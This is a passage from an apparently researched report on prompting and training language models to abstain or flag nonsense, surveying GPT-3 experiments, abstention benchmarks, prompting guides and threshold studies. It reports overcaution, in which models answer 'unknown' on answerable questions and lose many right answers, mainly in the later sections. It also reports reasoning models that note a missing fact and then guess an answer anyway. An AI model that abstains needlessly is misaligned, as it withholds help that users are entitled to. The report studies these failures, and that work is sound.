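Sabeti corrected the prompt in the first row after GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" He noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible "How" questions, and GPT-3 then answered correctly.

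These scores measure whether GPT-3 treated a question as sensible, regardless of whether its answer was correct. It gave wrong answers to four of the six questions about impossible things, for instance saying that a person can walk to Mars.

The prompt had no label for unknowable questions, which are sensible but have answers GPT-3 could not know, so GPT-3 had to call them nonsense or make up an answer. It said "yo be real" when asked what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar, which counted as an error. It also predicted that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055, which counted as sorting the question correctly, although it is a clear case of over-commitment.

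Sabeti also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as sensible questions, which the main count leaves out. The prompt included an example about how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 rejected three ordinary questions about rainbows in Hawaii, including why the islands have so many. Another example was about where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" but accepted "How do I learn to play piano?" It also gave the square root of 16, despite the banana example. GPT-3 seems to have learned partly what nonsense is and partly which words appeared in the nonsense examples.

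Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a current guide for its Gemini models, still warns that too many examples can make a model "overfit", or follow them too closely, and recommends varying them. Lack of variety seems to have been the main problem in Sabeti's case, since adding two more examples fixed the "How" error.

### Separating nonsense from not knowing

Hofstadter's essay in *The Economist* revived the subject in June 2022. A user called rictic replied on LessWrong, an online forum, that GPT-3 could spot Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions if the prompt included instructions to do so. The programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* (2022) gives the exact wording of the prompt, which instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer any question "about something that actually happened".

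This prompt had no worked examples, so GPT-3 could not match new questions against earlier nonsense. In a single short run, the user tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a sensible or a nonsense one, and GPT-3 reliably told them apart.

Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also saw a problem with the label "yo be real", because people might say it in response to a meaningful question if they could not be expected to know the answer, or if nobody would plausibly want to know it.

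Davis therefore asked GPT-3 to answer if it could, to reply "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it lacked the answer, and to reply "yo be real" to pure nonsense. The prompt had one example of each. The example for "I don't know" was a question about the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber while Lincoln was president.

GPT-3 still called some meaningful questions nonsense, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. The comparison is odd but has a simple answer, since there are nine muses and eight planets. GPT-3 also said "I don't know" to several easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. It gave a definite answer to seven questions and got five right. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was not reliable, and noted that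 the sample of about 25 questions was very small.

Davis also ran some of the questions with the LessWrong prompt, which lacked the "I don't know" label. The questions that had received "yo be real" received it again, but those that had received "I don't know" now received wrong answers. Without a suitable label, GPT-3 apparently treated these questions as ones it was supposed to answer. Davis's own prompt had added both the label and an example, so the example may also have contributed to the difference.

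### The objection that announcing nonsense makes it easy to spot

Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about what it proved. One argued that the prompt had made the task much easier by revealing that some questions would be nonsense. People rarely ask nonsense questions, so a model should initially assign a very low probability to any given question being nonsense. Someone who understands bridges and countries can still recognize that a question about carrying Egypt across a bridge is nonsense, but a model with a weaker grasp of them might need the warning.

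Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference the warning could make. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. A belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The commenter guessed that the starting belief might be 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and 1 in 3 with it.

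| Starting belief that a question is nonsense | Starting odds | Evidence needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 to 2 | 4 ÷ (1/2) = 8 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 4 ÷ (1/9,999) = 39,996 to 1, or about 40,000 to 1 |

With the announcement, a model thus needs evidence only about 1/5,000 as strong, so shallow clues could be enough. Suppose that each clue, such as two words that seldom appear together, is twice as likely in a nonsense question, and that the clues are independent. Three of them give evidence of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1. Without the announcement, a model would need 16.

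The same calculation also shows a drawback. Suppose a clue occurs in 80% of nonsense questions and 10% of sensible ones, a strength of 8 to 1. If a third of all questions are nonsense, 80% of those with the clue are nonsense. But if only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, a model that rejects every question with the clue will reject about 1,000 sensible questions out of every 10,000 to catch at most one nonsense question. The announcement was accurate in the LessWrong test, where a coin toss made about half the questions nonsense, but in ordinary use it would greatly overstate the chance that a question is nonsense.

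The objection is strong for GPT-3, which makes the mistakes we would expect from a model that relies on shallow clues. The question about muses and planets combines two distant subjects, and the rejected questions about Hawaii share words with a nonsense example.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that GPT-3's failure to object without a warning proves little, because it was continuing a text that looked like a quiz. The commenter had anticipated this, arguing that people sometimes write that a question is nonsense, so a good predictor of human text should sometimes do so too. That is reasonable, but people rarely do this in the middle of a quiz, and the quiz format may have outweighed even strong signs of nonsense.

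Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide better evidence, because they can identify a problem without a warning. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on questions that included maths problems with a missing fact. One problem gives the rate for a phone call after the sixteenth minute, but not the rate before then, and asks for the total cost. The 4-billion-parameter model often wrote in its reasoning that a fact was missing, but in more than two-fifths of those cases it then assumed a value and answered anyway.

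The researchers then added two sentences telling the model to answer if the given information was sufficient and to abstain otherwise. The share of unanswerable questions it handled correctly rose from 47.0% to 74.8%. Its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.3%, and it wrongly abstained on only 0.6% of them. If the prompt had only made the model more likely to abstain in general, it should have rejected more answerable questions too.

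This doesn't fully answer the objection. The two sentences permit "unknown" but also say that a question may be unanswerable, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the permission and the warning. The answerable questions were standard test items, which may seem less suspicious than Davis's odd ones. The results also concern abstaining when information such as a phone rate is missing, which is a different problem from a word with two senses.

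Some models also reject nonsense apparently without being warned about it. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, describes a 2026 test of 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms from fields such as law and medicine. Arena mentions no warning in the prompt. Across 88 model configurations, the share of replies that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's best result was 48%, for GPT-5.4.

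At least some models therefore don't need to be told that nonsense is coming. But the test contains no sensible questions, so a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the replies.

### Four replies that "unknown" can blur

Suppose someone asks again for "a bank that holds no money and never closes", and the model returns "unknown". That answer could mean any of four things, and each would give the person a different reason to do something else.

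| Reply | What it means | What the asker could do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | There may be such a bank, but the model can't name one | Look elsewhere |
| "Nothing fits" | There is no such bank | Drop or relax a condition |
| "The question makes no sense" | Nothing could count as an answer | Ask a different question |
| "Which meaning do you intend?" | The answer depends on the sense of "bank" | Choose a financial firm or a riverbank |

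Even when "unknown" stands for "I don't know", it can mean either that the model lacks the answer or that nobody has it. GPT-3 lacked the answer when Davis asked whether there are codfish in the Central Park Zoo's sea lion pool, but someone at the zoo could say. An example of a question that probably nobody can answer is what Cleopatra had for breakfast.

"Nothing fits" is easy to confuse with "the question makes no sense". Sabeti asked GPT-3 how many kidneys a pencil has and counted "yo be real" as correct, while admitting that the question technically makes sense and the answer is zero.

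None of the GPT-3 prompts from 2020 to 2022 had a separate label for ambiguous questions. OpenAI's phrase "no clear answer" might have covered them, but the reply "Unknown" would not have shown the user which word was the problem. These tests therefore show how GPT-3 handled nonsense and missing knowledge, but not whether such prompts prevent examples that fit the literal words but not the intended meaning.

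Researchers also often treat different replies as the same. The grading instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a widely used test, count both "I don't know" and pointing out a fault in the question as abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the single reply "I don't know" for six different reasons why a question may be unanswerable. A program can easily detect a fixed phrase, but a high score then shows only that the model abstained when it should have, not that it identified the reason.

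Other papers preserve more of the difference between kinds of question. The grading prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a suitable reply for each kind. For an ambiguous question, the model should acknowledge that the question has several interpretations. For "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", it can decline to answer or point out the false assumption. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses "I don't know" for flawed maths problems but also asks for an explanation, which can supply the reason that the label leaves out.

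*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) connects this report's two topics by treating a failure to abstain as an answer to a question the user didn't ask. One of its categories, "underspecified aim", covers questions whose intent is unclear. A model that names the Loire has in effect answered a question about riverbanks.

### Whether models can give the right reason

More precise labels are useful only if models choose the right one. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models did so on over 3,500 questions. A model could answer, say "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or say "Model Uncertain" if the question was clear but beyond its abilities.

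Each label received a score from 0 to 100, which was high only if the model usually used the label when it should and seldom when it shouldn't. Many models did much better at recognising a faulty question than at admitting their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for "Data Uncertain" and 29.0 for "Model Uncertain", while Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning scored 69.8 and 4.0.

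Extended reasoning often made this worse. On maths problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for "Model Uncertain" in its ordinary version and 0.0 in its reasoning version, although the reasoning version solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training a model to solve hard problems may lead it to treat every problem as solvable, and so to attribute its failures to the question.

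Asking for the reason doesn't seem to make models less accurate, since the two-label prompt produced similar accuracy to one that allowed a plain "I don't know". For two models examined more closely on one set of hard factual questions, the total number of abstentions was also about the same. The extra label mostly divided existing abstentions into two groups.

The label "Data Uncertain" is still too broad for someone who asks for an example, because a model would use it both for a word with two senses and for a maths problem with a missing number. There is also no separate label for "nothing fits", though a model could give that as its answer.

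### What developers now recommend

Current guides from AI developers mostly tie the permission to a particular task. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises users to "explicitly give Claude permission to admit uncertainty" and says this can drastically reduce false information, but gives no figures. Its sample prompt, about a company report, gives the model a sentence to use: "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." That sentence is more informative than "unknown" because it suggests more information might help.

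Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends two steps when a model may lack information or an ability. The model first checks whether it has what it needs, such as access to a newspaper's home page. If it can't confirm this, it replies "No Info" and stops.

In the guide, Google also warns against broad prohibitions such as "do not infer" or "do not guess", which can stop a model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. A prohibition goes further than permission to abstain because it discourages reasoning the user may need. But elsewhere in the guide, Google's sample prompt for keeping a model strictly to a given text tells it not to "assume or infer from the provided facts".

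The suggested wording for cases where nothing fits usually refers to a particular document. Anthropic's guide has Claude respond "No relevant quotes found" when a privacy policy contains nothing on the point, which leaves open whether the company has relevant rules elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) recommends filling a missing field with "null", a standard code for an empty value, rather than a guess. But a null termination field doesn't show whether the contract has no such clause or the file is missing a page.

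OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that absence of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no.'" In the bank example, a model that searches and finds no suitable firm should say only that it found none, unless it has good reason to believe that none exists. The guide's template for longer prompts has a place for rules on when to "retry, fallback, abstain, ask, or stop", and so treats abstaining and asking as separate choices.

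None of these guides includes a label for nonsense like "yo be real". They cover ambiguity more, but their advice depends on the task. Singh and Okcular suggest responding to an ambiguous question by asking up to three clarifying questions or presenting two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. In the same guide, they tell the model to cover all plausible meanings without asking when it does web research, and to "choose the simplest valid interpretation" when it designs interfaces.

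That last instruction is risky when the user asks for examples. It may keep a model from adding unwanted features to a program, but the simplest valid reading of a maths problem can make it trivial, as with several of the Erdős problems. A model following the same instruction might have a reason to choose the riverbank when asked for a bank.

Newer models may need less prompting to ask for clarification. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask where they would have made assumptions, though the guide gives no rate. The guide describes this partly as a drawback, because the model may stop when the user expects it to continue, so it supplies prompts that tell the model to infer the user's intent and "bias towards action". A developer who combined one of these prompts with permission to say "unknown" would be encouraging the model both to abstain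 and to continue, and would need to specify which instruction applies when a word has two meanings.

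## Whether permission to abstain reduces wrong answers

Developers' guides recommend giving a model permission to say that it doesn't know, but they offer no figures on whether this works. In experiments, permission usually reduces wrong answers, but it also reduces right ones. The size of both effects depends on the model, the questions and the exact wording. Most of the experiments used questions that have no answer or that models get wrong because they don't know a fact, so they show little about wrong answers that arise because a word has two senses.

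### What to count

A fair test of permission to abstain needs the abstention rate, the selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions the model answers), and the number of right answers lost compared with the same model without permission.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Given permission to abstain, it declines 20 of the 100. The number of wrong answers then depends on which 20 it declines.

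| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | – |
| Abstains mostly where it would have been wrong | 66 | 14 | 20 | 82.5% | 4 |
| Abstains at random | 56 | 24 | 20 | 70% | 14 |

The last two rows have the same abstention rate, and both have fewer wrong answers than the first. But random abstention removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so selective accuracy stays at 70%. Only the middle row shows a model with some ability to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

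Whether permitting "unknown" is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the middle row, the model gives 4 fewer right answers and 16 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. In the last row, it gives 14 fewer right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

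Benchmarks differ in how they score abstention. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and awards a point for each correct one. A model that abstains gets one point, so answering raises its expected score only if it would get more than one fact right on average.

Graders also have to decide what counts as an abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a 2024 survey, describes partial abstentions, in which a model says it can't answer and then guesses anyway. If the guess is wrong, one grader might count the response as an abstention and another as a wrong answer.

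### Permission to leave the answer blank

An independent project, *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, tested a very simple form of permission to abstain. Nine open models answered 247 obscure factual questions from random Wikipedia pages under two system prompts (standing instructions given before the user's question). One prompt specified only the answer format, and the other also told the model to leave the answer blank if it was uncertain. Another model graded each reply as correct, incorrect or doubtful.

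With the second prompt, 17.4% of the wrong answers became abstentions, compared with 9.5% of the right ones. The difference was 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.8), so the models did not abstain at random. But more than four fifths of the wrong answers did not become abstentions.

The effect of these rates depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, abstaining at these rates would remove about 12 wrong answers and 3 right ones. If it gets 80 right, abstaining would remove only 3 or 4 wrong answers and about 8 right ones. The two numbers are equal when the model gets about 65% right. A more accurate model would probably also abstain less on the questions it knows, so this calculation may overstate how many right answers would be lost.

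The effect also varied widely between models. It was largest in Llama-405B and Qwen-72B, which were also the most accurate without permission to abstain. OpenAI's open GPT-oss models showed no evidence of abstaining more on questions they would have got wrong. The test used only one wording of the permission, and a model graded the answers. The questions tested obscure knowledge and were not designed to use words with two senses.

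### Stronger warnings

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, compared stronger wordings. Their test, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of them, the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so abstaining is the right choice.

The researchers tried three versions of each prompt. The standard version listed the option to abstain without encouraging the model to use it. The second warned that wrong answers could have "extreme negative impacts" and told the model to abstain if it had the slightest doubt. The third added that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes.

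The table compares the first two versions for the largest and smallest of the six models. The factual questions came from PopQA and the academic ones from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test.

| Model and questions | Prompt | Right when an answer existed | Abstained when none did | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, factual | Standard | 91.2% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, factual | Warning | 87.0% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
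| GPT-4 Turbo, academic | Standard | 77.0% | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, academic | Warning | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, factual | Standard | 84.4% | 51.2% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B, factual | Warning | 49.0% | 96.6% | 91.0% |
| Mistral 7B, academic | Standard | 46.6% | 18.6% | 27.2% |
| Mistral 7B, academic | Warning | 26.6% | 71.4% | 37.1% |

The warning raised selective accuracy in every case, but Mistral lost far more right answers than GPT-4 Turbo did. On the 500 academic questions that had a correct option, Mistral's right answers fell by 43%, from 233 to 133, and its wrong answers fell by 63%, from about 221 to 82. That is only slightly better than abstaining at random. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 10 right answers on those questions, but it still chose a wrong option for most of the academic questions that had no correct one.

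The threat of prison generally helped the larger models, while the smaller ones often did better with the milder warning. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the longer instruction was harder for the smaller models to follow.

Asking a model to reason step by step before choosing helped more consistently. With both reasoning and the warning, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 59.0% of the academic questions that had no correct option and got 79.2% of the others right, both better than with the warning alone. The combination worked less well on questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that the models knew less about. GPT-4 Turbo's right answers on these questions fell from 48.0% with the standard prompt and no reasoning to 32.8% with the combination.

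Abstain-QA counts "none of the above" and "I don't know" as the same reply, so a model that determines all four options are wrong gets the same credit as one that could not determine the answer. Its three question sets test knowledge and reasoning, and none targets words with two senses.

### Questions that lack information

Users don't normally supply a list of options, and many of their questions leave something out. *AbstentionBench* gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that a model should not answer directly, such as those with unknown answers, false assumptions or missing details.

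The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and it varied widely between question sets. Models almost always abstained on one set of unknowable questions but hardly ever did on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones.

The researchers also tested a long system prompt that told the model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when there was too little evidence. It also told the model to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, lacked details or made a false assumption. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

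High precision is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many right answers the model lost by abstaining. If 90 of 100 questions were unanswerable, a model that abstained on all 100 would still have 90% precision. The prompt also described the kinds of question that call for abstention, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of permission alone. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as the models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

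Training a model to reason at length had the opposite effect. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

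Both reasoning models were more accurate but abstained less often, by 28 and 20 percentage points, which the paper averages and reports as a 24% drop. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate still, while its abstention rate stayed level or fell.

One question asked how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, but the researchers had removed the ladder's length and the speed of its base. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths that might fit the multiple-choice options and finally answered 6√2 metres per second.

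This seems to conflict with Abstain-QA, where reasoning helped, but prompting a model to reason is different from training it with rewards for correct final answers. Abstain-QA also gave models an option to abstain, whereas the ladder question listed only four speeds. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, about as often as the ordinary models, so the drop is not inevitable. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

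*AbstentionBench* comes closer than the other experiments to testing ambiguity. One of its question sets contains pronouns that could refer to either of two people, and another has a category of ambiguous questions. A third includes questions such as when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, without naming the team. But no set isolates words with two senses, so the results can't show whether the system prompt would stop a model from naming a riverbank.

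### Adding a check outside the model

A model may ignore an instruction to abstain, so a developer might add a separate program that blocks doubtful answers. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared the two approaches on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. Ten questions came with a text that contained the answer. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain. In those, the text was missing, lacked the answer or contradicted itself, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

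The program, which Hintsanen calls a gate, makes three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- **Agreement (A):** how often the model gives the same answer in three attempts.
- **Stability (P):** how similar its answer is when the question has different wording.
- **Coverage (C):** how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text.

It then calculates a "support deficit", S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and blocks the answer if S is greater than 0.55.

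| Model | Wrong replies with neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

In this table, a wrong reply is an incorrect answer or any answer where the model should have abstained. The instruction accounted for nearly all of the reduction in wrong replies. Adding the gate made no difference for the two newer models and prevented one wrong reply in 50 questions for GPT-3.5-turbo.

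The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. The models tended to pick one source and consistently repeat its answer in words from the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a support deficit of about 0.54, just low enough to pass. A consistent misreading of a word might also pass, because the gate measures whether an answer is stable, not whether it fits what the asker meant.

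With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but a single question is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

In a second test, the models received 100 questions with no supporting text, and any answer counted as an error. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate blocked between 98 and 100 answers from each model, so it can enforce abstention on a model that doesn't follow instructions well. However, a program that always abstained would have scored 100. Both tests concerned missing or conflicting evidence, not words with two senses.

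### Stating how sure the model must be

Permission to abstain doesn't specify how uncertain the model should be before it abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose prompts that state a confidence threshold instead.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on questions from two factual trivia sets to see whether permission to abstain reduces wrong answers. The table shows how much the average abstention rate on 500 of these questions varied with the wording of the prompt.

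| Addition to the prompt | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A rule with a 75% threshold | 20% |
| An instruction to say "I don't know" if the model doesn't know | 55% |
| The 75% rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The plain permission had a much bigger effect than the numerical rule. Other wordings of the same 75% rule produced rates from 9% to 35%. The value of the threshold had little effect. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule required more abstention at the higher threshold.

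The strictest prompt, which combined the 75% rule with the "I abstain" line, also eliminated most of the right answers. When the models had to answer every question, they got about 47 of 100 right. With the strictest prompt, they answered about 9, of which about 8 were right. The prompt therefore prevented about 50 wrong answers but lost roughly 40 right ones. Selective accuracy rose to 84%, but that measure does not count the right answers lost.

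A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. Moon tested this by giving models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asking whether to give that answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor estimates therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some models also factored in their own judgment of the answer.

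Applying the threshold outside the model gave better control. Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its answer was true, and used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability. A program then discarded answers below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method kept 46 of 100 answers, about 33 of them right, while the prompt with the "I abstain" line kept only about 7. But the conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia and applied it to a harder set with a 75% threshold, the method scored worse than abstaining on every question.

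Larger models seem to respond to the instructed confidence threshold, though imperfectly, as Kalai and colleagues found with four leading models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the proper weight. If the threshold rose by 10 points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 for it to be as willing to answer as before. Moon reports that, in the same research, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, a level at which a model should answer almost any question it has a reasonable guess at.

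The wording of a permission can also matter more than the size of a penalty. *I-CALM* (2026) compared a prompt that only requested an answer with prompts that permitted "I don't know" or stated payoffs. According to Moon's summary, explicit permission made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions, and models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. These studies concern confidence in factual answers. A model that has misread "bank" may be highly confident that the Loire has a north bank, so a confidence threshold would not necessarily make it abstain.

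There is less evidence about the newest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. In a ranking from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 14. Developers have released stronger models since. The ranking also doesn't compare the same model with and without permission to abstain, so we can't tell from it what effect permission has.

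### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models, IBM's Granite 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 4B. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. They tested the models on about 100 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and compared training with only adding an "I don't know" option and telling the model to use it unless it was certain.

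| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | No abstention | 46.8% | 53.2% | – |
| Granite 2B | Prompt only | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite 2B | Training, −0.25 for abstaining | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 4B | No abstention | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Qwen 4B | Prompt only | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 4B | Training, 0.3 for abstaining | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

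Training cut Qwen's wrong answers by about two thirds, far more than the prompt did. It also raised selective accuracy to 82%, compared with about 71% for the prompt. But the trained model gave 17.4 points fewer right answers than the prompted one, as well as 17.0 points fewer wrong ones. The two are therefore about equally good if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and training is better only if wrong answers do more harm than that.

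The reward for abstaining had to suit the model. When abstaining earns 0.3 points, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 65%. Granite was right less than half the time, and under this reward it learned to abstain on every question. Qwen, which was right about two thirds of the time, still answered more than half of the questions.

On maths problems without listed options, by contrast, the prompt alone made Granite abstain only 0.03% of the time. Rewarding abstention didn't help at first, because the model almost never said "I don't know" and so almost never received the reward. The researchers therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further training with rewards, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from about 50% to 26%, and its right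 answers fell from about 50% to 35%.

The medical results come from exam questions with known answers, so they don't show how either method would work with patients' own questions, which often leave out important details. The tests were also small and did not cover words with two senses.

Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to follow a stated threshold either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that penalizes mistakes more heavily as the requested threshold rises, but notes that this doesn't ensure that a model estimates its chance of success accurately. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training examples, and 31% at 50%, even though the 50% threshold is stricter. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly corrected this reversal.

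Even then, the learned caution depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, the model trained on two thresholds answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

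## When an "unknown" option displaces correct answers

A model allowed to answer "unknown" may do so even when it could have answered correctly. This is called *excessive abstention*, and it is the main harm that allowing "unknown" can cause.

Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WAKENLLM*, studied why models reply "unknown" to questions that have an answer. A 2026 revision, retitled *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, adds new experiments and argues that abstention can be "a surface pattern, rather than a genuine expression of uncertainty". The experiments show that an "unknown" option can displace many right answers, but they provide weaker support for the surface-pattern explanation.

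### A third answer to true-or-false questions

The main test used 1,000 logic puzzles, each with premises and a conclusion that was either true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated puzzles with deliberately odd facts, such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness". The other half came from FOLIO, which people wrote in more ordinary English. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first chose between "True" and "False", then repeated the puzzles with "Unknown" (or "Uncertain" for FOLIO) as a third option.

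| Average result | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 59% |
| Wrong | 21% | 6% |
| "Unknown" | – | 35% |

When prompts allowed "Unknown", the models chose it on 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The option removed about a quarter of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so the models were not abstaining at random. Selective accuracy, the share of attempted answers that were right, rose from about 79% to about 90%. Offering the option is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a third more harm than a right answer does good.

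The same option hardly changed the results on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge. With "Unknown" as a fifth choice, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. Difficulty alone can't explain the difference, because the models got only 51% to 73% of the multiple-choice logic questions right even without the option.

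These figures may not describe the public versions of the three models. Ling and colleagues used copies running on a partner company's own computers, which they say performed very differently from the public ones.

### Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean"

To test whether the word itself mattered, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know", and then with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The random words changed the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and by at most 6.2. Labelling the three options A, B and C, or moving "Unknown" to first or second place, also made little difference. They conclude that the models respond to the presence of an extra option rather than to its meaning.

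However, the prompt still indicated what "Cerulean" meant. The instruction was to decide whether the hypothesis was true, false "or undetermined given the facts", and the possible outputs were True, False and Cerulean. A careful person would also guess that "Cerulean" stood for "undetermined". The test shows that models can work out what an odd label is for, but a fair test of whether meaning matters would also remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

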